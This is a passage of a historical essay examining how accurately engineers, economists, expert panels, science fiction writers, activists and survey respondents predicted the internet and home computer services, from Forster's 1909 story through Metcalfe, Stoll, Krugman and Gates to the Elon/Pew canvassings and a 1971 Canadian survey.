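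Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), a review of the field for the Canadian government, put more of the blame on the forecasters. It observed that virtually all ideas for new services came from suppliers rather than customers. One of the consultants had helped list some 400 possible services in 1970, so they knew how easy it was to think of them. A striking number had then failed in trials with real users. The consultants warned against assuming that people would accept a service because engineers could build it. Canada had just committed about $9 million over four years to Telidon, its own videotex system.

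Videotex was the fullest test of the panels' picture of the home, because governments and large companies built it and tried to sell it. The British Post Office opened Prestel to the public in 1979, hoping to reach ordinary families, but many of its customers were businesses. In the United States, the newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after heavy losses. Videotex succeeded in France, where the telephone authority lent people Minitel terminals for free, at first mainly to replace the printed telephone directory, and millions of homes and offices took one.

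Chat services became some of Minitel's best-known attractions, although the planners had not designed the system for them. Elton found that communication among users also turned out to be very important in videotex generally, though its designers saw it as a way to deliver material that companies had produced. The free terminals also solved Baran's chicken-and-egg problem, because French households could get the machine without first being convinced of any particular use, and then find out what they liked doing with it.

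## How well did specialists foresee the public internet of the 1990s and 2000s?

Specialists foresaw the internet's growth and many of its technical problems, but they were much less successful at foreseeing its effects on people's attention, moods and relationships. The best-known quotations, however, give the impression that experts expected the internet to fail. Most of them come from Robert Metcalfe, Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman. All three predictions are genuine, unlike the remark about five computers attributed to Watson, but only Metcalfe was a network engineer. Stoll was an astronomer who used networks, and Krugman is an economist.

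### Metcalfe's collapse

Metcalfe helped invent Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers within a building, at Xerox in 1973, and later founded the networking company 3Com. By 1995 he was publisher of the trade weekly *InfoWorld* and wrote a column for it. On December 4 that year, he predicted that the internet "will soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University, which includes the sentence in an archive of early predictions, explains it as a forecast of overload.

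One of Metcalfe's reasons was overload. He wrote that the internet's circuits had already been overloaded on the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict, and that flat monthly fees could not pay for new capacity. If computers ever managed to deliver video, he added, the network would be unable to carry it.

Metcalfe also predicted weak demand. The ratings company Nielsen had just reported that 37 million North Americans had tried the internet in three months. According to another of Elon University's extracts, Metcalfe expected to learn in 1996 that most of them had "surfed for several hours and then went back to watching TV". He thought investors would tire of losses and local telephone companies would see no reason to offer faster lines. These forecasts fit badly with his first one, since a network that people abandon has spare capacity. Metcalfe partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the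 internet could not finance "continued growth, if there were any, but there won't be".

Metcalfe expected the trouble to pass. In a March 1996 column, which Rohit Khare (1996) reposted as *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, he called himself optimistic about the long run. He cited a market research forecast that the number of active web users would grow from 8 million in 1995 to more than 200 million by 2000, though he had some doubts about the forecast's definitions.

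Whether the collapse happened depends on how it is defined, and the original column did not define it. In July 1996 a member of an internet engineering mailing list quoted Metcalfe as counting any outage that cut off more than 50,000 people for more than an hour. The quotation survives in a reply by Kent England (1996), a network consultant. The following April, *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997) used a far higher threshold, the "gigalapse", which is a billion user-hours lost in a single outage. The biggest outage of 1996, at America Online in August, totaled 118 million lost user-hours. That is more than 2,000 times the July threshold of 50,000 user-hours, but about an eighth of a gigalapse.

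Metcalfe accepted the definition that made his prediction wrong. He had promised to eat the column if he was wrong, and in April 1997 he brought a cake decorated to look like it to a web conference in California, before an audience of about 1,000. The audience booed the cake, so he blended the page with water and ate the pulp, according to The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015). "I was wrong," he told network operators that month, although he also wrote that he stood by his story.

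England replied on the mailing list of NANOG (1997), a group of network operators, by marking ten predictions in the column. He gave Metcalfe four out of ten, all for predictions about business: disappointed investors, digital money that remained too complicated, disappointed advertisers, and telephone companies that were slow to invest. The advertising point was generous, since England wrote that the drift back to television "doesn't seem to be true", and a later marker would have taken back the point about digital money. Metcalfe got nothing for security, compatibility or video, and only partial credit for capacity, because of a remark about pricing. At least in the view of this one colleague in 1997, Metcalfe, an engineer, had predicted business better than engineering.

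Other people who ran networks had rejected the forecast before 1996 was over. Scott Bradner (1996), who worked at Harvard, pointed out in *the Net through doom colored glasses* that the internet consisted of hundreds of thousands of separately managed networks, so one company's failure would cut off its own customers without bringing down the rest. He mostly blamed the press for exaggerating Metcalfe's warning, although Metcalfe himself had used the words "catastrophically collapse". Two months later, in *Was Bob a year too early?*, Bradner (1997) was less confident, worrying that fiber was running short and that nobody might be able to supply fast enough routers. Telecommunications companies laid so much fiber over the next few years that a good deal of it sat unused.

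The engineer David Reed (2018), who had known Metcalfe since graduate school, thought Metcalfe's expertise had lapsed. In a message to the Interesting People mailing list, Reed observed that neither Metcalfe nor Stoll was a practicing engineer in 1995. He considered Metcalfe's 1993 prediction that wireless networking could never sustain itself more embarrassing than the prediction of collapse, because radio engineers knew in 1993 that it was wrong. Bradner and England, who were still working on networks, fit Reed's explanation, but Reed chose his examples already knowing how the predictions had turned out.

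### Stoll's complaints

Stoll had been online for two decades and was known for tracking down a computer intruder, so he knew the internet well as a user. His essay "The Internet? Bah!" (*Newsweek*, February 27, 1995) attacked other people's promises about it.

The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the essay with an introduction that makes Stoll's predictions look worse than they were. It says he predicted that the internet would die after 1996 and quotes him as writing that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s", but neither statement appears in the reprinted essay.

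Stoll's real mistakes were mostly about shopping and reading. He made fun of the idea that people would order airline tickets, reserve restaurant tables and shop from catalogs online, and he wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He answered "Uh, sure" to Nicholas Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Negroponte was right about this, though he was wrong about the satellites and cuff links. Amazon began selling books online in July 1995.

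Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil*, which came out at about the same time, contains bolder claims. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes several: video on demand would "remain a dream", the telephone would not merge with the computer, and Big Brother would not easily trace people because information about them cost so much to uncover. Stoll made this last forecast even though he had become famous for tracing a stranger through computer networks.

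Most of Stoll's reasons accurately described the internet in 1995. People had no trustworthy way to send money over it, and reading a book on a screen was a chore. His local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. When he searched the web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he spent 15 minutes on results that included an eighth grader's biography and a broken computer game. But he wrongly treated these faults as permanent when companies were already paying engineers to fix them.

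Stoll's complaints about people have proved more accurate. He wrote that anyone could speak on Usenet, so "few listen", and that the noise came with harassment and anonymous threats. Without editors or reviewers, he argued, readers could not tell what was worth reading. He also wrote that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, which was a better forecast than the IBM panel's enthusiasm for home teaching. As The 1995 Blog points out, the internet was already noisy, so Stoll was describing the present more than predicting the future. Members of Human-Nets had complained about flaming in 1981. But Stoll was arguing with people who expected networks to make government more democratic, and he was right that the noise would not go away.

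The evidence on Stoll's claim that computers "isolate us from one another" is mixed. Most adults who went online at home in 2000 were writing to other people, which counts against the claim. But the writer Nicholas Carr, interviewed for Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), cited research suggesting that smartphones may make personal relationships shallower. That is closer to Stoll's other complaint, that a chat line is a "limp substitute" for meeting friends over coffee.

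In 2010 Stoll replied to readers on Boing Boing and called the essay a "howler". He said he had been trying to counter the many claims that the internet would solve everybody's problems. He added, "Now, whenever I think I know what's happening, I temper my thoughts."

### Krugman's fax machine

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a June 1998 article in the technology business magazine *Red Herring*, Krugman (1998) predicted that the growth of the internet would slow drastically. He wrote that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

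In the article that contains this prediction, Krugman argues that technology had been a disappointment. He went back to *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn, and found that about a third of the 100 innovations Kahn considered very likely had arrived, mainly in information processing. Krugman thought faster computers had not become correspondingly more useful, since word processors had hardly improved in ten years, and information technology employed no more than 3 or 4 percent of American workers. He could equally have concluded from his count that computing was the field where bold forecasts came true.

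In his argument about the internet, Krugman disputed Metcalfe's law, named after the same Metcalfe. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Enthusiasts took this to mean that a network's value grows with the square of its size. Krugman answered that "most people have nothing to say to each other!"

Krugman was right that most pairs of people have nothing to say to each other, but it doesn't follow that the internet's growth would slow. Suppose each person only ever writes to 50 others. The number of connections in use is then 25 times the number of people, so it grows in proportion to the membership, more slowly than the square. That gives nobody a reason to stop joining, because people go online to reach a few particular friends, however many strangers are there. Krugman underestimated how much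 people would use the network to talk to each other, as many of the ARPANET's planners had.

The prediction was one of six that *Red Herring* printed with the article. Krugman also expected productivity to drop sharply in 1998 and inflation to pass 3 percent in 1999, and neither happened. People rarely mention the one he got right, which was that oil supplies would be disrupted or food prices would rise sharply within 20 years. Both oil and food prices soared in 2007 and 2008.

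Krugman at first misremembered the source of his internet prediction. In 2013 he told *Business Insider* that it was from a playful piece for *The New York Times Magazine*, written as if by someone looking back from 2098. Snopes found that piece, from 1996, but it did not mention the fax machine. When Snopes asked again, Krugman said he must have written the *Red Herring* article quickly, had been trying to be provocative, and "got it wrong".

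In a 2014 interview quoted by Econlib (2014), Krugman said that he had "greatly underestimated the economic impact" of information technology. In a 2023 newspaper column, however, he defended the economic part of his forecast, arguing that the productivity figures supported the skeptics because the gains from information technology were modest and lasted only from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* also separates the economic forecast from the one about conversation, which it gives "a total zero".

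Krugman's 2023 argument has some merit, but it supports a weaker claim than his earlier comparison with the fax machine. He compared the internet with the washing machine, which about one in five American households had in 1920 and nearly all had by 1970. The internet could matter less than the great household inventions and still matter far more than the fax machine.

### Gates's tidal wave

Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, was one of the specialists who forecast well in these years. On May 26, 1995, three months after Stoll's essay, he told his executives in *The Internet Tidal Wave* (Gates, 1995) that the internet was the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981. He expected low-cost communication to reach most businesses and homes within a decade, and nearly every personal computer to go online. Both were good forecasts for the United States. Gates also explained that the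 growth would continue because more users attracted more content, which in turn attracted more users. This was a better account of the web than anything in Metcalfe's column or Krugman's article.

The memo was confidential, so Gates was not writing to impress customers, although he made much the same argument in a newspaper column that year. But he came to this view late. *25 years on bill gates internet tidal wave memo a seminal document* (The 1995 Blog, 2020) quotes Jon Mittelhauser, a principal of the browser company Netscape, as recalling that in 1994 Microsoft "didn't even know what a web browser was, really". Mittelhauser worked for a rival, but Gates himself admitted that he had raised his opinion of the internet in several stages. By the time of the memo, Netscape had 70 percent of the browser market, and Gates had browsed for ten hours without finding any Microsoft Word documents.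 Like the engineers who praised network mail in 1976, he was extending a trend he could already see.

Gates's misses were mainly technical. Petri's *20 Years Later* reprints the memo, in which Gates expected an explosion in the use of ISDN, a digital telephone line several times faster than a modem. Most households in the United States skipped ISDN and went from modems to cable or faster telephone lines. He also expected that within three years the internet would be able to guarantee enough capacity for sound and video, using a telephone-industry technology called Asynchronous Transfer Mode. Metcalfe had the same technology in mind when he wrote that the internet of 1996 would fail to carry video. Both men believed video needed something like a reserved line, though they reached opposite conclusions about the internet's future. Ordinary internet connections eventually became fast enough to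 carry enormous amounts of video without guaranteed capacity.

Gates was less accurate about uses. His most detailed example is a person planning a trip, who clicks a button and talks to a travel agent working from home. Most travelers came to plan trips without an agent. He did mention, as a "scary possibility", that somebody might build a device much cheaper than a PC but powerful enough for the web. This concern proved justified, since by 2015 far more people were reaching the web on mobile devices than on PCs, and Microsoft's rivals made the popular devices.

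*The Road Ahead*, the book Gates published that November, has a similar record. It describes a pocket-sized "wallet PC" for carrying money, tickets and messages, much like a smartphone. But it gave the internet too small a role, and Gates revised it the following year to correct this.

### An archive of predictions

People remember these four forecasters because of how their predictions turned out, so a collection that includes both correct and incorrect predictions is better evidence. Elon University and the Pew Internet project built such a collection, the Elon archive, from statements about the internet made between 1990 and 1995 in books, articles, speeches and congressional testimony. Each entry gives the quotation, its context, the speaker's background, the date, the publication and a topic.

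The archive includes more than failed predictions, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Its compilers split long articles into separate entries, so Metcalfe's column alone accounts for at least seven. They also worked after the fact, as shown by the archive's biography of Metcalfe, which mentions that he ate the column in 1997.

Some of the technical experts in the archive made good social forecasts, especially about problems. Elon University quotes a 1995 prediction by Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, that viruses would become an extremely serious problem within a few years. He reasoned that a criminal on a network could attack a million people, rather than the one he might attack with a gun. Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick, who wrote a 1994 book on internet security, foresaw that portable computers would be hard to protect because they would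 leave the networks that guarded them. Roy Want at Xerox, who had invented a badge that reported its wearer's position every 15 seconds, expected people to have dozens of such devices around the office, the car and the home. He called the technology a "double-edged sword". Each of these forecasters expected a problem they already faced in their own work to spread.

### What the panel of 2004 expected

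The archive partly inspired a series of surveys in which Elon and the Pew Research Center asked invited experts about the internet's future. They ran 12 between 2004 and the end of 2020. They call these surveys "canvassings" because the samples were not random. The respondents came from technology companies, government, think tanks and universities, so many were not technical experts in the strict sense.

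The first survey asked how much the internet would change various institutions over the next decade, from 1 for no change to 10 for radical change. Pew Research Center's *The Predictions and Respondents’ Reactions* (2005) gives these average scores:

| Institution or activity | Average score |
|---|---|
| News and publishing | 8.46 |
| Education | 7.98 |
| Workplaces | 7.84 |
| Medicine and health care | 7.63 |
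| Politics and government | 7.39 |
| Music, literature, film and the arts | 7.18 |
| International relations | 6.74 |
| Military | 6.53 |
| Families | 6.24 |
| Neighborhoods and communities | 6.16 |
| Religion | 4.69 |

News was a good choice for first place. One respondent predicted that newspapers would slowly die as readers moved to websites, blogs and message boards, and James Brancheau, a media analyst, expected future profits to go to new "digital media titans" such as Google and Starbucks. Education was probably ranked too high, as it had been in the 1970 surveys. Families and neighborhoods ranked near the bottom, which looks too low because much of their conversation moved to social media during the decade.

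Respondents also reacted to the statement that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would increase trust in society. Most had serious doubts. Some questioned whether people could handle larger networks or would find them meaningful. Many agreed that networks would grow but not that trust would increase. They were right, because online networks became huge and few people would now say that they made society more trusting. But responses to a two-part statement are hard to score, and Elon University has explained that it deliberately built several layers into the questions to provoke discussion.

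Metcalfe also answered the survey. Nine years after predicting its collapse, he wrote that the internet would replace schools, reverse the movement of people to cities and push governments toward democracy. None of this had happened by 2014, so this time he had expected too much. He also predicted, a few months before YouTube existed, that video blogs would replace television channels. That was exaggerated, but he was right about the direction of change.

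### The forecasts for 2020

Four of the later surveys, conducted between 2005 and 2011, asked about life in 2020. In December 2020, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson revisited eight of the topics and interviewed some of the original respondents for *Predicting the Internet*. They gave percentages for seven of the topics but no overall score, so the verdicts in the last column below are approximate.

| Asked in | Statement about 2020 | Response | Was the majority right? |
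|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Cheap mobile access for anyone, anywhere | 56% agreed | Partly; many people still had none |
| 2005–06 | Much more efficient and responsive institutions | 72% agreed | Doubtful |
| 2007–08 | Much greater social tolerance, thanks largely to the internet | 56% disagreed | Yes |
| 2007–08 | Few lines between work and personal time, "and that's OK" | 56% agreed | Yes on the first half |
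| 2009–10 | The internet has made people more intelligent | 81% agreed | Doubtful |
| 2011 | Technology firms protect users from government interference | 51% agreed | Only in some countries |
| 2011 | English has displaced some other languages online | 57% disagreed | Yes |

The panel was close to evenly split in five of the seven cases. It agreed strongly only that people would be smarter and institutions better, and those are two of the weakest forecasts in the table. Strong agreement was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in these cases, though seven are too few to prove a general pattern.

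Several individuals made good forecasts by thinking about the user. David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, rejected the forecast about English in 2011 because he expected people to want their own languages online. He later said it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. Susan Mernit, a former executive at Yahoo and America Online, doubted in 2007–08 that virtual reality would become mainstream, partly because many Americans had too little free time for it. 'Gbenga Sesan, who runs a digital rights organization in Nigeria, expected mobile phones to blur the line between work and home.

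The respondents foresaw the spread of mobile access better than its effects. Carr, who had warned in 2008 that the internet was damaging people's concentration, said in 2020 that smartphones and social media had reshaped behavior with "stunning" speed. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had expected more polarization and extremism, but not that people would live in separate realities in person as well as online. By contrast, Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, was surprised at how slowly organizations had changed.

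Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, who had argued against Carr, admitted that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He said that he and other futurists had thought of the internet as a technology for information, when it was a medium for interaction, and that they should have realized this from the popularity of early chat programs.

It is unclear how far these results apply to specialists in general. People chose whether to take part, the respondents changed from one survey to the next, and Vogels and colleagues warn that the results are not "projectable to any other population". People who volunteer to write about the internet's future may well be more excited about it than colleagues who ignore the invitation, which could explain why 81 percent expected it to make people smarter. With such a sample, a difference between 51 and 57 percent means very little.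 Vogels and colleagues also chose their eight topics with hindsight, from a much longer list (the 2009–10 survey alone had ten scenarios). The sampling does not affect Cascio's admission, though, because he was describing a mistake in reasoning that he recognized in himself and thought most of his profession had shared.

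## Did writers, activists and the general public see further?

Some writers and activists understood better than the expert panels how people would treat one another on a network. Most of them had technical training or worked closely with engineers, so few were true outsiders. Ordinary people were good at naming problems they already had, and they worried about how a home computer would affect family conversation. But the fullest survey of their wishes left out the use that turned out to be most important.

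### Two stories about life on a network

In E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", published in 1909, people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. The main character, Vashti, "knew several thousand people". She sees and talks to her son, on the other side of the world, through a glowing plate she holds in her hands. She lectures on Australian music for ten minutes to listeners who stay in their own rooms. After she cuts off contact for three minutes, all the calls she missed reach her at once. People ask whether she can recommend the new food and whether she has had any ideas lately.

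In "The Machine Stops" (1909), Forster foresaw video calls, huge circles of casual acquaintances and constant interruption. A son complains to his mother that he sees "something like you" on the video plate but does not see her, which is close to what Stoll wrote about chat lines in 1995. Other parts of the story look much less like the present, since the characters send written messages by pneumatic tube and have nearly stopped traveling or touching one another. Forster gave no date, so nobody can test his timing.

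Forster had studied classics and history at Cambridge and had no technical background. He later described the story as a reaction to one of H.G. Wells's early utopias. He could, however, draw on the telephone, which subscribers to a London service called the Electrophone could already use to listen to plays and church services.

Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1946, the year Sir Charles Darwin thought one computer might be enough for Britain. In the story, every home has a "logic", a machine with a screen and a keyboard that connects to a "tank", a building full of stored facts and recorded broadcasts. People use logics for video calls, weather forecasts, share prices, racing results and bookkeeping, and to look up who lived in the White House under President Garfield.

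The trouble starts when a logic with a manufacturing flaw begins to answer every question anyone asks, including how to get rid of a wife. The married narrator's old girlfriend uses the service to track him down. A technician says "Logics are civilization!" and refuses to shut down the tank, because business, news and personal calls all depend on it.

Leinster foresaw that people would look things up all day, an activity that Baran's respondents put near the bottom of their list in 1970. He also foresaw dangerous instructions, the loss of privacy and a society that could not turn the system off. He did not foresee that users would supply much of the material themselves. His crisis is easier to end than the real ones, because the narrator finds the one faulty machine and puts it in his cellar.

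These stories were unusual. According to the entry *Prediction* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, early science fiction was "ridiculously askew" about computers because writers were so taken with robots that they hardly noticed real computers. The entry notes that one or two stories foreshadowed the internet. It also credits Frederik Pohl, whose novel *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialized in 1965 and 1966, gives everyone a portable "joymaker" that works as a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, reference library, secretary and pocket bar.

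Forster and Leinster noticed things that the panels of 1970 overlooked, possibly because a story needs characters who want something from each other. Forster had to imagine a mother who is too busy for her son, and Leinster a woman looking for a man she used to know. A survey about the market for services has no such people in it. But a story also needs something to go wrong, which pushes writers toward collapse and disaster. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that these writers mostly describe what could happen, often as a warning, and seldom think of themselves as forecasters.

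### Clarke on television

Arthur C. Clarke thought of himself as a forecaster, and film of two of his broadcasts survives. In 1964 he told viewers of the BBC's *Horizon* that transistors and communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on earth, even without knowing where those friends were. He predicted that "men will no longer commute, they will communicate," and that perhaps within 50 years a person would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London.

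Mobile phones had made the first forecast true well before 2014. The second was true for some office workers by then, though most of them still commuted. Clarke wrongly thought that cities might not exist by 2000 because people would have no need to gather in them. Baran made the same mistake in his essay on the new media. Clarke also said that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, but such operations have remained rare, so Clarke predicted the capability better than its use.

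Clarke also suggested in the 1964 program that humans could breed intelligent apes to do their housework, and joked that the apes would soon form trade unions. People who share clips of the program usually leave this part out.

In 1974 an Australian television reporter brought his young son to a computer room and asked Clarke what the boy's life would be like in 2001. Clarke said the boy would have a screen and keyboard at home for talking to his "friendly local computer". He would use it to get his bank statements and theater reservations, and would take it as much for granted as the telephone. This was accurate, and the date was about right, since roughly half of American households were online by 2001. Like McCarthy, Clarke expected a terminal connected to a shared machine. Also like McCarthy, he didn't mention people using computers to communicate with each other, although ten years earlier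 he had talked about people reaching their friends.

Clarke is a poor example of a non-specialist because he was an expert, at least on satellites. He had a degree in mathematics and physics, and he worked on radar for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. His 1945 article on communications satellites appeared in *Wireless World*, a magazine for radio engineers.

### The activists of the 1970s

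Ted Nelson studied philosophy and then sociology, and took a computer course at Harvard in 1960. He coined the word "hypertext" for writing with links that readers can follow between documents, and published it in a 1965 paper for a computing conference. In his self-published *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974), he told ordinary readers that they "can and must understand computers NOW". He wanted people to read, write and publish on screens, using a worldwide library of linked documents that he called Xanadu.

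Nelson's plan for Xanadu was the closest anyone came in the 1970s to describing the web. He put public writing at its center, while most expert panels had seen the public only as customers. But he expected a much better system than people got. Xanadu's links would work in both directions and never break, whereas the web's links go one way and often lead nowhere. Xanadu would also automatically pay authors a small amount whenever someone used their words, but writers on the web mostly work for free or for advertising money. Licklider and Taylor had made a similar mistake about email.

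Nelson forecast his own project poorly. Programmers worked on Xanadu for decades without finishing a product the public could use. John Walker, who had written about the slump in home computers, invested his company's money in Xanadu in 1988 and predicted that it would be on sale by 1989 and begin to change the world by 1995. By 1995 the web had begun to change the world, but Xanadu was still unfinished.

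The Community Memory project had a smaller aim and got results sooner. In August 1973 its organizers put a teletype in Leopold's Records, a shop in Berkeley, California, and connected it by telephone to a time-sharing computer in San Francisco. Anyone who walked in could add a notice, label it with keywords and search for other people's notices. The organizers intended it for practical exchanges such as housing, jobs and rides.

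People did post such notices, and musicians looking for other musicians took to it quickly. Visitors also typed poems, jokes and arguments. Somebody asked where to find good bagels, and one of the replies gave the phone number of a baker who would teach people to make them. Another visitor posted strange commentary under the name of a character from William Burroughs's novels. Within months, people with no connection to computing research were using a public network to write for strangers, a use missing from Baran's list of thirty services.

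The organizers had not predicted all of this, but they had left room for it, much as Van Vleck had at MIT when he argued for a mail program with uses "which we would discover". Community Memory was more of an experiment than a forecast. It covered a few sites in one unusual part of California, and the first version lasted about a year and a half, so it is weak evidence of how quickly other people would want a similar system.

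### Hiltz and Turoff

In 1978, the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz and the computer scientist Murray Turoff, who had built EMISARI for the US government, published *The Network Nation*, about computer conferencing. Members of a computer conference write to one another through a computer whenever it suits them, and the computer stores the whole discussion. Hiltz and Turoff predicted that Americans would use networks to exchange "vast amounts of both information and social-emotional communications" with colleagues, friends and strangers who shared their interests.

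Hiltz and Turoff's forecast stands out for the phrase "social-emotional", which put the emotional side of networks on the same level as the exchange of facts. They wrote this 42 years before Cascio admitted that he and other futurists had missed the emotional side. Licklider and Taylor had written about online communities in 1968, but mostly about people working on shared problems.

Hiltz and Turoff were less accurate about the form online communication would take. They hoped for well-organized conferences with tools for voting and structuring debate, but most people ended up using plain email, web forums and later social media. They had the advantage of watching real users, both on EMISARI and on a conferencing system for scientists that Turoff was running at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and they were promoting their own work. Their forecast therefore resembles those of the engineers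 who praised network mail in 1976 after using it themselves, except that one of the pair was trained to study groups.

Of the forecasters described so far, only Forster was clearly a non-specialist. Leinster, whose real name was Will Jenkins, patented a method of combining actors with a projected background in films. Nelson helped the computer scientist Andries van Dam build an early hypertext editor at Brown University. Lee Felsenstein, one of the founders of Community Memory, was an electronics engineer who later designed one of the first successful portable computers. Some writers who wrote about other technologies also drew on engineering knowledge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Jules Verne took advice from engineer friends, and that Nevil Shute, whose 1948 novel *No Highway* warned of metal fatigue in aircraft shortly before several crashed because of it, had spent years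 as an aeronautical engineer.

These cases suggest that it helps forecasters to know something about the technology while asking a question about people, but they can't show that ignorance of engineering helps.

### What Canadians wanted in 1971

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella group for computing associations, and *Time* magazine sponsored a national survey of attitudes toward computers. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) later reported that 92 percent of adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, and described this as virtually the same as the 1971 result. A short report in the magazine *Computer* probably describes the 1971 survey, and its title gives the main finding: *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972).

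Such questions measure mood, and almost no answer to them could turn out to be wrong. A Canadian government survey from the same year is more useful because its questions were about particular services. Interviewers for the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) questioned 1,030 people across the country in June 1971, after group discussions and individual interviews in Toronto and Montreal.

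Half the respondents had heard that people might one day have a computer service connected to their homes. When asked whether families would ever have one, 54 percent said yes and 34 percent said no. The share who said yes was 80 percent among men under 30 and 33 percent among women of 50 or over. The question had no deadline, so everyone who said yes was eventually right.

The interviewer then told them that many experts expected such connections within ten or fifteen years, and gave them a list of 52 services. Thirty percent of respondents rejected all of them. Only two services were strongly wanted by at least 40 percent. Reports on traffic and road conditions drew 42 percent, and emergency medical service drew 41 percent. About 30 percent strongly wanted each service in the next group, which included route maps, timetables, travel reservations, a first diagnosis before seeing a doctor,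 a library of films, help with income tax and a catalog that compared prices.

Nearly everything on this list later became common, although people now tend to check the traffic on a phone in the car rather than on a terminal at home. The survey's analysts noticed that respondents were mostly asking for help with problems they already had.

The Canadians were also more accurate about education than IBM's panel, which had put home teaching first. In Canada, 58 percent agreed that computers would improve the quality of education, and the Toronto discussion groups endorsed educational uses more warmly than any others. Yet none of the six kinds of course on the list, from high school subjects to languages, reached even the 30 percent group. People apparently approved of computer teaching in general but did not much want it at home, which roughly matched what happened over the next thirty years.

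The list had no service for sending a message from one home to another, an omission that reflects the researchers' thinking more than the public's. The closest was a cheap copy of a letter, sent between post offices, which the recipient would still have to collect. Only two entries would have introduced private individuals to each other, a dating service and a way to find a sports partner, and neither was in the group of popular services. A study by the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that by 2017 about 39 percent of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met online. Interest was low in 1971 partly because many of the respondents were already married, and most people who would use a dating service in 2017 had not been born.

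Respondents seem to have understood that computers would affect the next generation more than their own. Only 11 percent thought that computers would change their own lives greatly or entirely, but 50 percent thought so about the lives of children, and a child who was ten in 1971 was 39 in 2000.

The group discussions contain the best social forecasts in the survey. Some men in Toronto foresaw that people might no longer need to leave home or deal with each other face to face. Women in Montreal feared that the machine would replace "the talking back and forth in their homes". They also feared that their children would understand it better than they did, which would weaken parents' authority. Others worried that people would lose the ability to remember things if they could get any information at the touch of a button. Nicholas Carr's warnings about concentration, and complaints about families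 who sit together looking at separate screens, closely resemble these fears.

The analysts took the fears less seriously than they deserved. They called the objections they heard in Montreal "more psychological than real" and suggested that any program to change how Canadians felt about the computer might count as "therapy". To their credit, they also warned that the results were "frozen in time" and could not predict trends.

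Not all of the public's worries came true. Seven in ten Canadians agreed that computers would cause unemployment, and computers did eliminate many clerical jobs, but a larger share of Canadians had jobs in 2000 than in 1971. The public's optimism could also be mistaken. In the poll that Friedrich reported in 1983, 67 percent of American voters thought the computer revolution would raise production and therefore living standards, and 68 percent thought it would improve their children's education. Nearly every expert panel of the period shared the belief about education.

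### Can people say what they will use?

Elton thought that potential customers' opinions were worthless for predicting demand. The Canadian survey suggests that this is too harsh about what people want but about right on what they will pay for. When respondents estimated the monthly worth of the services they strongly wanted, 71 percent gave a figure between $1 and $24. (This is presumably a share of those who wanted at least one service, since 30 percent wanted none.) That range includes both Baran's estimate of household spending and the average bill at The Source in the early 1980s, yet only 0.03 percent of households subscribed to The Source. The comparison is rough, because The Source was American and offered only some of the services the Canadians had chosen, but those differences can't explain such a large gap between how many people wanted services and how many subscribed.

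In *The Adoption and Application of Computer-Based Telecommunication Technologies by Home Consumers*, Ducey (1983) objected that researchers too often treated a new product as a single unit, so their findings might not apply to other products. His doctoral research at Michigan State University instead started from people's needs, such as getting information or managing their time, and the features that would serve those needs. Students telephoned a random sample of residents of East Lansing, Michigan, and asked how important various services would be to them and how much they would pay.

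People who cared most about controlling their own schedules already owned more communication products and said they would pay more for computer services. None of the other needs predicted ownership or willingness to pay. Ducey suspected that people could think of the new technology only as a way to save time, and that someone would have to show them its other uses.

Ducey admitted that asking people to value services they had never used was questionable. He was somewhat reassured by the finding about schedules, because the same need was associated with products people had actually bought. But he collected all the answers in the same interviews and did not check what respondents bought later, so his study can't show that stated wishes predict behavior.

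His survey did lead him to one good forecast, that computer services would probably spread the way the telephone had. He had found that people's telephone habits predicted how much they valued the new features, and he reasoned that people pick up a telephone because they want something in particular, while they watch television largely from habit. The early home internet, used mainly for email, was much more like the telephone than like television.

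Ducey also ran a separate Delphi study of telecommunications experts. They rated how well each of several technologies, from broadcast radio to satellites, could deliver the services on the consumers' list, and they preferred two-way cable and the telephone. American homes did go online by telephone line and later by cable. But because the experts judged technical capability and the consumers judged whether they wanted the services, comparing their answers can't establish which group had more foresight.

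Ducey's most useful idea was to distinguish two ways people take up a technology. In what he called functional displacement, the new thing does an old job better or more cheaply. In functional placement, people discover a need they did not have before. He thought displacement was much easier to predict, because people can't easily ask for something they don't know could exist. The Canadians' favorites, such as traffic reports and tax calculations, were all old jobs.

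But email also served an old purpose. It replaced letters and telephone calls, which everyone in 1971 understood, so the Canadians could probably have given a sensible answer about it if the researchers had asked.

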